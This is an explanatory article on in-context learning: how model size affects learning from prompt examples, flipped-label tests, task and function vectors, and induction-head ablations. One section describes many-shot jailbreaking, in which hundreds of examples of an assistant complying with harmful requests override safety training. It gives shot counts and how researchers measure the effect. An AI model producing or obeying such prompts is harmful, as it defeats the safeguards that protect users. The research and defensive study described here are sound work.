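# Model size, learning from examples in the prompt, and the risks of many-shot prompting

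## Learning from examples in a prompt

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to improve at a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model. A language model is a program that reads a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once people start to use the model. In-context learning is useful because a few examples can replace a new round of training. It can also draw a model away from behaviour that its developers trained into it, so researchers have asked whether larger models are more easily influenced in this way, and whether the change is visible inside the model before it appears in its answers.

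A prompt might contain no instruction, only three lines: "France → Paris", "Japan → Tokyo", "Kenya →". A capable model will continue with "Nairobi". If the first two lines were "France → Europe" and "Japan → Asia", the same model with the same weights would continue with "Africa". An example consisting of a question and its answer is called a shot, so both of these are two-shot prompts. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, and many-shot prompting means giving a model dozens to thousands of them in one prompt.

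Much of this vocabulary goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They varied only the prompt and never updated the weights for a task. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit in the prompt. They also trained smaller models, from 125 million weights upwards, and found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot performance often grew with model size.

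Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it saw in training. The capitals task looks like recognition, because the model must have learned the fact about Nairobi in training, and the examples only indicate which familiar task to perform. This matters for safety because a model trained to refuse certain requests may still have everything it needs to comply with them, in which case it would not have to learn anything new from the examples.

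### Inside a transformer

These models are transformers, which pass every token of the prompt through a stack of layers. The layers compute numbers called activations, and they compute them afresh for each prompt. Since the model's weights stay fixed during in-context learning, whatever it has learned from the examples must be somewhere in the activations.

At each token position the model keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step for the last token of the prompt as

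hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, mₗ is the output of a component that works on one position at a time (a multilayer perceptron), and each aₗⱼ is the output of one attention head. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes how much weight to give each earlier token, and what it adds to the residual stream depends mostly on the tokens with high weight. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, has 28 layers of 16 heads each, or 448 heads. The largest Llama 2 model, from Meta, has 5,120.

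Because the layers work by addition, a researcher can record what a single head contributes in one run, average it over many prompts, or insert it into another run. This makes it possible to ablate a head, which means disabling it to see what depends on it. Setting the head's output to zero may make the model fail for reasons unrelated to the head's function, because later layers may never have received such a value in training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, therefore replaced each head's output with its average over a set of tasks. They also ablated heads at random for comparison. Any such study needs this control, because a loss of accuracy is weak evidence that a particular head matters if disabling any other head would have reduced accuracy as much.

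### Copying and where it stops

The best-understood mechanism of in-context learning is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" a more likely continuation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, Anthropic, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers do this together. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of "sat" also contains information about "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head gives high weight to the position with the matching information and raises the probability of the token there. Because this requires two layers, a single-layer transformer has no induction heads.

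The rule works for any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by a test on a sequence of random tokens, repeated once. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it must make that token more likely to come next. Because the sequence is random, a head cannot pass the test by relying on memorised phrases.

They went further and proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. Across 34 transformers, they found that induction heads form early in training, in the same short period in which in-context learning improves sharply. When they disabled these heads in small models, much of the improvement went away. They describe their evidence for large models as mainly correlational. They measured in-context learning as the difference between how well a model predicts the 500th token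 of a text and how well it predicts the 50th, which is different from accuracy on a task with a handful of examples. Yin and Steinhardt later found that disabling heads affects the two measures differently.

In the capitals example, the prompt ends with an arrow, and the earlier arrows preceded "Paris" and "Tokyo". A head that strictly copied what followed them would promote those two, and both are wrong. The correct answer, "Nairobi", appears nowhere in the prompt, so a head cannot copy it. The model has to combine a rule from the examples with a fact in its weights. Olsson and colleagues anticipated such cases and suggested that some heads complete patterns by similarity, where the earlier tokens only resemble the current ones. That may well be so, but the model would still need to represent internally what "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo" have in common.

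*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposed that the model compresses the examples into a task vector, a pattern of activations that represents the task. If the examples pair countries with their capitals, the vector represents "give the capital", and the later layers apply it to the last country in the prompt. Todd and colleagues independently found a version they call a function vector, which they built by summing the average outputs of a small set of attention heads. This vector made models perform a task on prompts with no examples.

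### When the examples show unwanted behaviour

After pretraining, a language model's first, long training on text, developers add safety training before they release the model. This is fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or reinforcement learning (training by reward) that teaches the model to refuse or avoid harmful behaviour. Many-shot jailbreaking counteracts this training by putting many examples, or shots, of undesired behaviour in the prompt. Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested it in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) on models of the time, including Claude 2.0. The shots in their main experiments showed an assistant complying with requests that a safety-trained model would refuse. On Claude 2.0, five shots had no effect, but 256 worked consistently.

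A longer context window made this possible. The context window is the limit on how many tokens a model can take in at once. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples of an ordinary task. At the start of 2023, a typical window was about 4,000 tokens, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of the research. That is some 3,000 words, using ITPro's estimate of about 750 words per 1,000 tokens. The longest prompts of Anil and colleagues ran to about 70,000 tokens, more than seventeen times as many. They could give Llama 2 fewer shots than the other models they tested because it accepts only 4,096 tokens.

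The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the longest windows have grown about thirtyfold a year since mid-2023. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced a window of a million tokens for two models, nearly 500 times that of GPT-3. The software developer Simon Willison noted on 13 March 2026 that the company charges no premium for using all of it. Developers could rule out many-shot jailbreaking by going back to short windows, but they would lose the ability to work through a long document or a large body of code, which is the reason for having long windows.

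### Measuring a change before it shows

One can measure progress on the capitals by counting correct answers. Counting works badly for behaviour that is very rare, as harmful answers from a safety-trained model usually are. Many of the experiments therefore use negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to a particular answer:

NLL = −ln p

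A lower negative log-likelihood means that the model gives the answer a higher probability. Suppose a model gives "Nairobi" a probability of 0.05 when the prompt has no examples. The negative log-likelihood is then 3.0. If two examples raise the probability to 0.5, the negative log-likelihood falls to 0.69. It would be zero if the probability were 1.

Negative log-likelihood can reveal changes in the probability of rare answers that sampling would miss. If a set of examples raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a researcher who samples a hundred answers before adding the examples and a hundred after will almost certainly see no harmful answers, and might conclude that the examples did nothing. Yet the negative log-likelihood drops from 13.8 to 9.2. To measure it, the researcher supplies the harmful answer and reads off the probability that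 the model assigns to it, so the model doesn't have to produce the answer itself. Anil and colleagues give this sensitivity as their reason for using log-probabilities. They average the figure over many final questions and many random draws of examples, so that no single prompt determines the result.

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its negative log-likelihood is the sum of theirs. An answer of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total of about 69. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, base their graphs on the average per token, which can't be compared directly with a total for a whole answer. They rightly describe the measure as a proxy, since it concerns one particular wording and a model can comply in many others. Part of a fall in negative log-likelihood may also come from the model picking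 up the length and style of the answers in the prompt, without becoming more likely to give harmful ones. It is therefore best to measure both the probability of a fixed answer and how often the model actually complies.

### An argument in four claims

These pieces suggest an argument about large models and long prompts. The argument consists of four claims that need separate evidence, though people often state them together.

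1. Larger models learn more from examples in the prompt. The results for GPT-3 and its smaller relatives point this way. Anthropic words the claim with some caution, as a tendency that holds "at least on some tasks". Nor does it follow at once that larger models are easier to jailbreak, because a larger model might learn faster from the examples and yet start from a much lower probability of misbehaving.

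2. Models learn unwanted behaviour from examples in the same way as they learn harmless tasks. Anil and colleagues found that negative log-likelihood falls along the same type of curve in both cases as the number of shots grows, and they take this as some evidence of a shared mechanism. It is only some evidence, since two different processes can produce curves of the same shape.

3. Task vectors carry the unwanted behaviour from the examples to the answer. Hendel and colleagues worked with simple tasks whose answers are a single token, and they say themselves that harder tasks may need more than one vector. A reply to a harmful request can run to several paragraphs, and the model must also set aside a trained refusal to give it. (Task vectors in this sense are activations. An older use of the same name, for a direction in the space of a model's weights, has no part in the claim.)

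4. Reading or changing those vectors could predict or prevent the shift in behaviour. Prediction asks less of the vectors than prevention does. A vector that merely accompanies the change would serve as a warning, provided that it moves before the answers do. To prevent the change by altering a vector, one needs the vector to be among its causes, and one must be able to alter it without also taking away the model's ability to learn that the capital of Kenya is what comes next.

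## Examples that contradict what a model knows

On the capitals task, a model that learns from the examples and a model that only recognises the task will both answer "Nairobi". Their answers differ only when the examples contradict what the model learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) ran two tests based on this idea on models of many sizes. Their results bear on the claim that larger models learn more from examples.

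### One film review, two tests

Suppose a model has to label film reviews, and the prompt ends with the review "a warm and very funny film". In an ordinary prompt, the examples label praise "positive" and complaints "negative", and the model should answer "positive". In the flipped-label test, every example has the opposite label. A model that goes by the usual meaning of the words will still answer "positive", while one that follows the examples will answer "negative".

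The second test uses labels unrelated in meaning to the task, such as "bar" for praise and "foo" for complaints. The model can learn which label to use only from the examples.

Wei and colleagues scored the flipped-label test against the true labels, so a low score means the model followed the examples. Guessing at random between two labels gives 50%. A model that is right 80% of the time on ordinary prompts would still score 80% if it ignored the flipped examples, and 20% if it followed them perfectly.

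The experiments covered five families of models. GPT-3 came in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, and Google's PaLM came in three, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, or fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. The other two families, InstructGPT and Codex, are OpenAI models of undisclosed size. Each prompt contained 16 examples per label, for a total of 32 in a task with two labels.

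### What changed with size

Flipping all the labels reduced the accuracy of text-davinci-002, the largest InstructGPT model, from 90.3% to 22.5%. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and many stayed at or above 50% even when every example was wrong. With the unrelated labels, the two smaller PaLM models did no better than guessing on a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, while the largest did much better.

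Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override what a model learned in pretraining emerges with scale, but some of their results fit this conclusion poorly. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, fell only to about 50%, so they grouped it with the "small" models, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that size explains the behaviour. On one dataset, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, accuracy fell for models of every size. When the task was to sort lists of numbers by a hidden linear rule, with no words involved, the size of the PaLM model made little difference. The PaLM results are the best evidence on size alone, since those models share their training data and procedure.

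Models nearly always followed unrelated labels better than flipped ones. For text-curie-001, a mid-sized InstructGPT model, the difference on film reviews reached 74 percentage points. This model could learn arbitrary labels for praise and complaint, but it mostly kept to the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative" when the examples reversed them.

Instruction tuning widened that difference. With unrelated labels, Flan-PaLM 8B beat PaLM 8B by 9.6 points on average, but no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance when all the labels were flipped. Wei and colleagues infer that the tuning strengthened both the ability to learn labels from examples and the reliance on familiar meanings, with a larger effect on the latter. But OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which scored 22.5%, also belongs to an instruction-tuned family, so instruction tuning may not protect models from misleading examples in general.

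The examples used in tuning seem to have a large effect on whether a model follows flipped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), a follow-up led by Jerry Wei, describes fine-tuning Flan-PaLM further on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels. The ability to follow flipped labels then rose by an average of 26.5 points at 8 billion weights, 33.7 at 62 billion and 34.0 at 540 billion, although the tuning data contained no flipped labels. Each model had the same number of weights before and after, so size can't account for these gains.

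### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, give names to the two abilities that these tests pull apart. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the look of the examples and then applying what pretraining taught. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from inputs to labels. They define the first by a condition on the model's probabilities. For a new input x and k examples, a model that only recognises the task satisfies

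p(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)) = p(y | x, {x₁, …, xₖ}, {y₁, …, yₖ})

The model has the input-label pairs on the left side, but on the right it has only the inputs and the labels, with no information about which label belongs to which input. If the two sides are equal, shuffling the labels among the film reviews would not change the model's answer.

To measure recognition alone, Pan and colleagues gave each example a random label. To measure learning, they replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed any wording that described the task. They ran both versions on 16 classification datasets with GPT-3 and two families of open models from Meta, LLaMA and OPT.

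Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and as the number of examples increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with both model size and number of examples, so task learning depended on model size. It rose more steeply for classifying sentiment than for the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

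The two sets of experiments gave conflicting results for one model, however. Pan and colleagues found that the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 needed only 16 examples to do as well with abstract labels as with correct ordinary ones. Wei and colleagues found that when "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual labels, the same model's performance fell more than that of smaller models in its family on many tasks. The datasets and prompts differed, and the size at which task learning appears probably depends on both.

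The distinction between task recognition and task learning may be less clean than the definition suggests. As Pan and colleagues point out, a model might handle abstract labels by mapping them back to concepts from pretraining, so that "bar" comes to stand for "positive", which would be an elaborate kind of recognition. However, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) provides some evidence of a division inside the models, identifying largely separate attention heads for recognition and learning.

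### A theory of distraction

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation of why size matters. It proves, for two very simplified transformers, that a larger model takes in more features of the examples, including useless ones, and that noise in those features misleads it.

The first predicts a number. Each input x is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and its label y is a weighted sum of them, with weights that change from task to task. The transformer has one layer and one attention head, without the usual non-linear steps. Given M examples, its prediction for a new input x′ is

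ŷ = (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ U x′

where U is a matrix that training adjusts. The rank of U, the number of independent directions in the input that the matrix can use, stands for the size of the model. Shi and colleagues prove that the best matrix of rank r keeps the r directions in which the inputs vary most and discards the others. A larger model keeps those and adds weaker ones.

The extra directions help if the task depends on them. If it depends only on the first r, a model with the higher rank r′ does worse. When the pretraining prompts are long, its expected squared error is larger by about

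(r′ − r)(S + σ²) / M

where S is the variance of the true labels and σ² that of random noise added to the labels in the prompt. With 16 examples and eight superfluous directions, the penalty is half of S + σ². With 256 examples it is one thirty-second, because random errors average out.

In the second model, the label is the product of two hidden features, each +1 or −1, and the number of attention heads represents model size. The best small model is a part of the best large one and covers only the important features. In an example where two of eight features are important, the small model lets in half as much noise as the large one.

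These are theorems about the best possible solution for artificial data, and rank or head count is a poor proxy for the size of a language model. Shi and colleagues add that the difference in robustness appears only if both pretraining and the prompt contain noise. A more serious problem is that random noise differs from a consistent flip. If every yᵢ in the formula changes sign, the prediction changes sign too, whatever the rank of U. The smallest model would follow flipped labels as closely as the largest, because nothing in it corresponds to a settled meaning of "positive". In the second model, the units come in mirrored pairs, so flipping every label changes no prediction at either size. The theory can therefore explain why scattered errors in the examples might hurt a large model more, but not the complete reversal that Wei and colleagues observed in large models and not in small ones.

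Shi and colleagues also ran a flipped-label test on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion weights, using 16 examples in all. Accuracy fell further in the larger models, and the effect was at least as strong in models without instruction tuning. When they inserted an irrelevant sentence beside a film review, attention in the final layer of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 linked the label mainly to the review, while the 70-billion-weight version linked it to both sentences. This fits the idea that larger models take in more of the prompt, but the comparison covers only two models.

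### Tests on newer models

The trend is harder to see in recent small models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using at most eight examples per prompt. The table gives accuracy on film reviews, scored against the true labels, with eight examples in the prompt.

| Model | Correct labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
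| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 90.7% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 93.1% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, no instruction tuning | 91.9% | 37.4% |

Within the Gemma family, the middle model resisted the flipped labels best, and the order was the same on a second set of film reviews. The Llama model without instruction tuning fell well below 50% accuracy with a quarter as many examples as Wei and colleagues used. Its instruction-tuned version fell less, just as Flan-PaLM fell less than PaLM.

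Krishna Kumar nevertheless concludes that models of this size cannot override the meaning of their labels, citing an override rate of exactly zero. That rate is zero by definition, because it counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible. The accuracies are more informative, but they probably understate how much the models would override label meanings with longer prompts, since the untuned Llama was still at 66.4% with four examples and dropped 29 points with the next four. The prompts also told the models to classify the sentiment of each review, which conflicts with the flipped examples. The experiment included no model above 12 billion weights, so it provides little evidence about the largest models.

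Even smaller models can learn a reversed label under some conditions. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) covers models that replace some or all of their attention with another mechanism, the state-space layer. On tasks that test understanding of a given text, models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights got better at giving the flipped answer as the number of examples increased. Models built on attention improved the most. This result makes a strict size threshold hard to defend, although larger models may still tend to follow contradictory examples more readily.

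There is less support for the broader idea that larger models are easier to distract. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the example inputs but kept every label correct. For instance, they reworded film reviews with negations and changed the labels to match, or added irrelevant numbers to arithmetic problems. Accuracy on unaltered questions fell across several generations of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and it tended to fall more in smaller models. Wei and colleagues had found something similar when they took the examples from one collection of film reviews and the test items from another. The smallest InstructGPT model's accuracy dropped from 80% to 54%, while a much larger model's stayed at 93%. Large models may respond more to a consistent rule in the examples but be less affected by irrelevant variation.

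### From odd labels to refusals

Shi and colleagues suggest that the noise in their labels can represent attempts to obtain harmful answers, such as how to make poison. Neither their proofs nor the flipped-label tests cover such attempts. A user who flips the labels on thirty reviews has in effect set a convention, and a model that adopts it may be doing what the user wants. Safety training gives a model no particular reason to resist that convention, though it does give it a reason to resist harmful requests. The strength of this training can also differ between two models of the same size.

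The relevance of the flipped-label results to jailbreaking depends on which ability a jailbreak uses. The model may only have to recognise that the prompt shows an assistant who complies, and Pan and colleagues found that recognition was flat across model sizes. If so, the flipped-label results give no reason to expect larger models to be more vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking. If the examples instead have to overcome the refusal, much as flipped labels overcome the meaning of "positive", size could matter. Only direct measurements of jailbreaking on models of different sizes can settle whether it does.

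The number of examples needed also varies between behaviours. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), reversing the labels in a financial sentiment task took substantially more examples than shifting a model into a different persona. A model that still uses the ordinary meaning of "positive" after many flipped labels may therefore change its persona after far fewer examples.

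## Which attention heads carry the task, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters

Behavioural tests show that models of different sizes respond differently to the same examples, but not why. One possible reason is that they rely on different attention heads. A small model might mostly use induction heads to copy tokens from earlier in the prompt, while a larger one uses other heads to build a representation of the task, which it then applies to the last input. Yin and Steinhardt tested this idea in 12 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters (weights), by disabling each kind of head separately. They used a 2023 procedure to find the heads that represent the task.

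### Making a vector for antonyms

Suppose the task is to give the opposite of a word. The prompt contains pairs such as "tall → short" and "early → late" and ends with "noisy →", which a capable model will continue with "quiet". Hendel and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last arrow, after one of the middle layers, and used that whole vector as the task vector. They then gave the model a prompt with no examples, such as "empty →", and overwrote the residual stream at the arrow with the recorded vector. If the model answers "full", the vector must have supplied the task, since the prompt doesn't specify it.

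The word "noisy" could leave traces in the recorded vector, so the experiment used a dummy word for the recording and other words for the test. In seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, inserting the vector preserved about 80 to 90% of their accuracy with examples. With neither examples nor vector, the figure was only 10 to 20%. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses this comparison to define when a task vector has formed. Inserting it must give an accuracy close to that with examples and above that without them.

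An inserted vector can override the examples in the prompt. Given examples of picking the last item of a list, the model did so 95% of the time. When Hendel and colleagues kept those examples but inserted the vector for picking the first item, the model gave the first item 78% of the time.

Todd and colleagues wanted to know which heads put the task into the residual stream. They ran the model on many antonym prompts that it answered correctly and averaged the output of each head at the last token:

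āₗⱼ = (1/|P|) Σ aₗⱼ(p), summed over the prompts p in P

where P is the set of antonym prompts and aₗⱼ is the output of head j in layer l. The averaging removes most of what is specific to "noisy" or "empty" and keeps what the prompts have in common.

Next they shuffled the answers, so that a prompt contained pairs like "tall → late" and "early → short". These examples no longer show the relation, and the model is less likely to answer "quiet". They ran the shuffled prompt p̃ again and replaced the output of a single head with its average from the good prompts. The score of the head is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer y:

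CIE(aₗⱼ | p̃) = f(p̃ | aₗⱼ := āₗⱼ)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

CIE stands for causal indirect effect, and f(p̃)[y] is the probability the model gives y after the prompt p̃. If "quiet" has a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled prompt and 0.16 once the head is restored, the head's CIE is 0.06. Todd and colleagues averaged the CIE over many prompts and all their tasks, so a head that helps only with antonyms ranks low.

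Finally they took the set A of highest-scoring heads and added up their average antonym outputs:

v = Σ āₗⱼ, summed over the heads in A

This sum is the function vector for antonyms. A stays fixed across tasks and only the averages change, so the same heads also give a vector for capitals. A contains 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2 model. The vector was added to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms and capitals.

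| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These accuracies count only questions that the model answers correctly with ten proper examples, so GPT-J recovered a little over half of its ten-example performance from the vector alone. It recovered far more when the prompt also contained shuffled examples. Shuffled examples still show what kind of answer the user wants, and the vector may supply only part of that information.

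The table is weak evidence about the effect of size. GPT-NeoX has more than three times as many weights as GPT-J but did no better. Llama 2 did much better, but Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, while the other two models were each trained on fewer than 500 billion.

A function vector contains more than a list of likely answers. It can be converted into words by treating it as the model's final output. The vector for capitals then gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", but the one for antonyms gives "lesser", "counterpart" and "wrong", which relate to reversal. When Todd and colleagues rebuilt the antonym vector from its top 100 words, its accuracy without examples dropped from 48.2% to 4.8%. They also found that the vectors lose their effect if inserted in late layers, which suggests that the layers after the insertion find the opposite.

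Some vectors can be combined by addition. Todd and colleagues calculated a vector for giving the capital of the last country in a list from the vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and giving the capital of the first country. It reached 60% accuracy on GPT-J, compared with 32% for ten ordinary examples. The same calculation for antonyms reached only 7%.

### Disabling one kind of head and sparing the other

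Yin and Steinhardt studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion, and Llama 2 with 7 billion. They gave every head in these models two scores. The function-vector score is the causal indirect effect defined above, averaged over tasks. For the induction score, they used the repeated-sequence test for induction heads, with 50 random tokens, and added up the weight that the head gives to each token it should copy:

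S(a, r) = Σᵢ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

where r is the first copy, r′ the second, and a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) the attention weight from one position to the other. They averaged over 1,000 such sequences and scaled the result to lie between 0 and 1.

The 2% of heads with the highest induction scores were mostly different from the 2% with the highest function-vector scores. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on function-vector score. This correlation complicates ablation. If a head does some of both jobs, disabling it as an induction head also damages the function-vector mechanism, and a researcher may attribute the drop in performance to the wrong mechanism.

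To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt disabled the heads with the highest induction scores, except those in the top 2% for function vectors. They also disabled the heads with the highest function-vector scores, except those in the top 2% for induction. They disabled between 1% and 20% of a model's heads at a time, replacing each head's output with its average, and compared the result with disabling random heads. Each prompt had ten examples. They chose the function-vector heads using 26 tasks and measured the damage on 19 others, with 100 prompts per task, so that the heads were not selected to suit the test tasks.

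Without the exclusion, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. With the exclusion, removing induction heads did about as much harm as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap between them widened with model size. The results were similar when Yin and Steinhardt replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with the output of another head.

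This is good evidence that few-shot performance in the larger of these models depends on more than copying, but the comparison is somewhat uneven. The function-vector score measures how much a head helps the model give the right answer in a few-shot prompt, while the induction score only measures where a head attends in random text. So it is not very surprising that heads with high function-vector scores matter more for few-shot accuracy. Testing on separate tasks prevents overfitting to particular tasks, but it doesn't remove this difference between the scores.

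The size trend is also less certain for the smallest models. The exclusion is much coarser in the smallest Pythia model, where the top 2% of 48 heads is a single head, than in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where it spares about 20 of 1,024. The smallest model also had very low function-vector scores, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small for function-vector heads to emerge. The scores did not rise steadily with size. They were highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters and low in Llama 2, although removing the function-vector heads did more damage in larger models.

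Models with 7 billion parameters are far smaller than frontier models. GPT-3 had 25 times as many parameters in 2020. The ablations show a trend over a hundredfold range of small models, but it may not continue in larger ones. Todd and colleagues found working function vectors in a model with 70 billion parameters, but they did not compare the importance of the heads that produce them with that of induction heads.

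### The exception at 2.8 billion

Ablation shows that a model needs certain heads. Yin and Steinhardt also tested whether the output of those heads is enough, by adding function vectors to prompts with shuffled examples. This recovered most of the accuracy that most models had with correct examples, but not in Pythia 2.8B.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the width of the heads may explain why Pythia 2.8B is an exception. Each of its heads builds its output from 80 numbers, compared with 128 in the Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. A narrower head might carry a weaker task representation. However, the heads of the largest GPT-2 model use only 64 numbers, and Yin and Steinhardt do not list that model as an exception. Relative to the total number of parameters, the heads of Pythia 6.9B are also narrower than those of Pythia 2.8B.

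Hendel and colleagues tested a 2.8B Pythia model, and the vector they took from its whole residual stream worked about as well as in other models. Pythia 2.8B may therefore represent tasks well, but in a form that a sum over the top 2% of heads doesn't capture. If so, the exception is a reason to be cautious about the extraction method more than about whether task representations exist.

### Why an earlier measure pointed to induction heads

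Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why their own findings differ: the earlier ablations did not control for the correlation between the two kinds of head, focused on small models, and measured in-context learning differently. They consider the last reason the most important.

The earlier measure compares predictions of the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Yin and Steinhardt call it the token-loss difference. They calculated it for 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of training text, and then disabled the same heads as before.

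The order of importance was reversed for the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads, though the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads. The order probably reversed because ordinary text repeats names and phrases. A head that copies can use those repetitions to predict the 500th token, but copying can't produce the opposite of "noisy" from a list of other antonyms.

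Both results can be right because they concern different abilities. It is less clear which applies to many-shot jailbreaking. Yin and Steinhardt used ten examples, whereas a many-shot prompt may contain hundreds. The many-shot experiments also rely on negative log-likelihood over long contexts, which is closer to the token-loss difference than to few-shot accuracy. Induction heads could therefore matter more in the many-shot experiments than the few-shot ablations suggest.

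### From copying to tasks during training

The Pythia developers saved copies of their models at many points in training, so Yin and Steinhardt could follow individual heads over time. They used eight copies of each of the seven models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply and then levelled off. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and their scores kept rising until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared and improved gradually afterwards.

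Many of the heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They suspect that induction comes first because copying is easier to learn, and that it helps some heads develop the function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it because it works better on tasks.

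Yin and Steinhardt also consider another explanation, that a function-vector head combines induction with something else, so its induction score falls only because it now performs several functions. This fits less well with the ablations, where removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance considerably. The stepping-stone account is also incomplete, since some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. As future work, they propose a direct test, which is to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still develop.

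Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, found a related change with a different method. They calculated what each head does on average for each pair of tokens across a large body of text, then replaced the heads with these averages. Early in training, the replacement made no difference to how well the models predicted real text. Around the time induction begins, it started to make predictions worse, and the effect grew as training continued. This held for Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. The result supports the view that models begin to use the specific content of a prompt at about this stage, though it does not show that function-vector heads need induction heads first.

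### Other ways to choose the heads

Todd and colleagues' procedure requires a separate run for every head and every shuffled prompt. Adler and colleagues selected heads by how far their output on a task departs from its expected average, which takes one run. They report that the resulting vectors transfer tasks about as well as those from the original procedure. Because two different criteria produce vectors that work similarly well, function vectors are less likely to be an artefact of one way of scoring heads. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) applies the original procedure to prompts that present the task in other ways, such as a written instruction.

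A third criterion leads to a result that seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. Yang and colleagues looked for separate heads for task recognition and task learning in models with 3 to 34 billion weights. They worked with classification tasks, where a small set of labels contains every possible answer. Each word in a model's vocabulary has a vector, and the model gives the word a high probability when its final output points in the direction of that vector. The recognition score of a head is the length of the part of its output that lies in the space spanned by the vectors of the labels:

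‖Proj(a)‖

where Proj(a) is the projection of the head's output a onto that space. A head with a high score makes all the labels more likely. The learning score measures how strongly the head, within the same space, favours the right label over the wrong ones.

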